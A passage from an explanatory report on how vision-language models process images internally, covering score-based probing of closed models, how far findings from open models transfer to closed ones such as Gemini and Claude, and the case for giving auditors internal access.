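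An outsider could try the same experiment on a closed model that returns scores, using pictures with known contents. In these models, half the number of layers was about 16 to 20, so Google's former limit of 20 alternatives might just have been enough. But the researchers used the same tokens for every picture, while an interface returns whichever tokens scored highest in each reply, so some of the probe's inputs would often be missing.

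Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest that users could also recover the information by asking the same question many times. This seems practical only for the most likely tokens. A token with a probability of one in a million appears on average once in a million replies, and many tokens in the longer lists may be about as rare after a yes/no question.

If the experiment worked on a closed model, it would show that the final state at the answer position contained the information, since the model computes its scores from that state. It wouldn't show which visual tokens had held the information or how the information reached the answer. Output scores have also revealed facts about the last layer of a production model, and providers then restricted access to the scores.

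### Can findings from open models be applied to closed ones?

Outsiders mostly have to learn about a closed model's internals by assuming that it works like open models. This assumption is much safer for some findings than for others.

The positions of particular heads transfer only between related models. Visual retrieval heads were in nearly the same places in models built on the same language model, but Bi and colleagues found almost no correlation between head scores in different model families. An outsider usually can't check which language model a closed system was built on, and so can't infer which layers contain its visual retrieval heads, if it has any.

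More general findings have a better chance. Researchers have found heads that attend to the relevant object in models from several families, and masking a few of them has usually harmed the ability to locate objects. It would be surprising if the leading closed models had nothing similar, provided that they are transformers that process images as tokens. But exceptions are common even among open models:

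- Gemma-4's visual sink tokens affect its output much more than those of most other models.
- The Jacobian lens worked well on GLM-5.2 but poorly on three smaller models with the same image encoder.
- In Chameleon and Emu3, much of the visual information passes through a single token, which plays no such role in LLaVA-OneVision.

The last exception may matter most because Google has said that Gemini, like Chameleon and Emu3, learned from images and text together from the start. LLaVA, the most studied family, may therefore be a poor guide to Gemini, although Serra and colleagues could not tell whether joint training caused the bottleneck. Gemma is a more natural choice, since Google builds it with research and technology from Gemini, but the two may still process images differently.

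Outsiders can use a closed model's answers to test some predictions drawn from open models. In LLaVA, for example, the visual tokens can attend to a question only if it comes before the picture. If a closed model works the same way, the order might affect its accuracy, which anyone can test by asking the same questions before and after the picture. A difference in accuracy would fit the prediction, but it could also arise because one order was more common in training.

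Salazar and colleagues' results show how little a model's answers can reveal about its mechanism. Qwen3-VL-4B could still name drawn shapes when they blocked either the direct route from the image to the answer or the route through the question. The intact model and both altered versions would look alike to someone who saw only their answers.

### What developers have published about their own models

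Developers can study their closed models with every method in this report, but they have published little about how those models process images. Two of the main examples come from Anthropic. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for meaningful directions in the hidden states that Claude 3 Sonnet produced from text alone. One direction they found represented the Golden Gate Bridge and also responded to photographs of the bridge. The other is the picture of a face that Gurnee and colleagues decoded with the Jacobian lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

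Both results suggest that these models represent some visual content in the same directions as text, as LatentLens found in open models. That makes it a little more reasonable to expect findings about the readability of visual states to hold in closed models. But there are few examples, and Anthropic chose them. They also don't trace how information gets from image patches to an answer, so there is still no public evidence from these models about the routes and attention heads that researchers have studied in open ones.

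### Should auditors get more access?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's inputs and outputs. With access to its internals, auditors could search for failures more efficiently, study the model's mechanisms, and fine-tune it to look for hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also recommend giving auditors information about how the developer built and tested the model, such as its documentation and training data.

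Ordinary queries are enough for some audits of image processing. If a regulator wants to know how often a model mistakes a red traffic light for a green one, testing it on a large set of labelled photographs gives a better answer than any probe. Internal access matters more if the regulator wants to know why the model makes the mistake. Covering the light in the photograph can't show whether the encoder lost the colour or the language model didn't use it. Probes and interventions could provide evidence, although the problems with VELens's estimates show that access alone isn't enough to answer the question.

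Developers have reasons to refuse access. Someone who obtains the weights can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and internal states may reveal design choices to competitors. Even ordinary outputs are useful to competitors, who can train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. OpenAI deletes stored reasoning when a customer switches to another model family or a less capable model, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation.

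Fedzechkina and colleagues' results also raise a privacy concern, because scores can reveal details of a picture that aren't in the answer. The person who uploaded the picture can already see those details, so the concern matters mainly when a service passes the scores to someone else. Privacy is therefore a weak reason to withhold scores from an auditor who supplies the test pictures.

Developers can give auditors more than text outputs without handing over a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors run experiments through a special interface, having them work at the developer's offices, and binding them by contract. Charnock and colleagues also favour such an interface.

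Most experiments in this report could be run through a special interface that doesn't release raw internal states. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the visual tokens' states from all 32 layers contain about 75 million numbers per picture, or 150 MB. But an auditor who wants to know whether 20 attention heads matter for locating objects needs only the model's accuracy with and without them. The developer could run the auditor's code and return those two numbers. Many such results together might still reveal something about the model's design, so the developer would probably want to limit or review the requests.

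The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had run the code correctly and on the model that customers use. The auditor could check the first fairly easily by having the developer run the same code on an open model, where the right results are known. To check the second, the auditor could compare the audited model's answers with those from the public interface, though this might miss small differences between two versions of a model.
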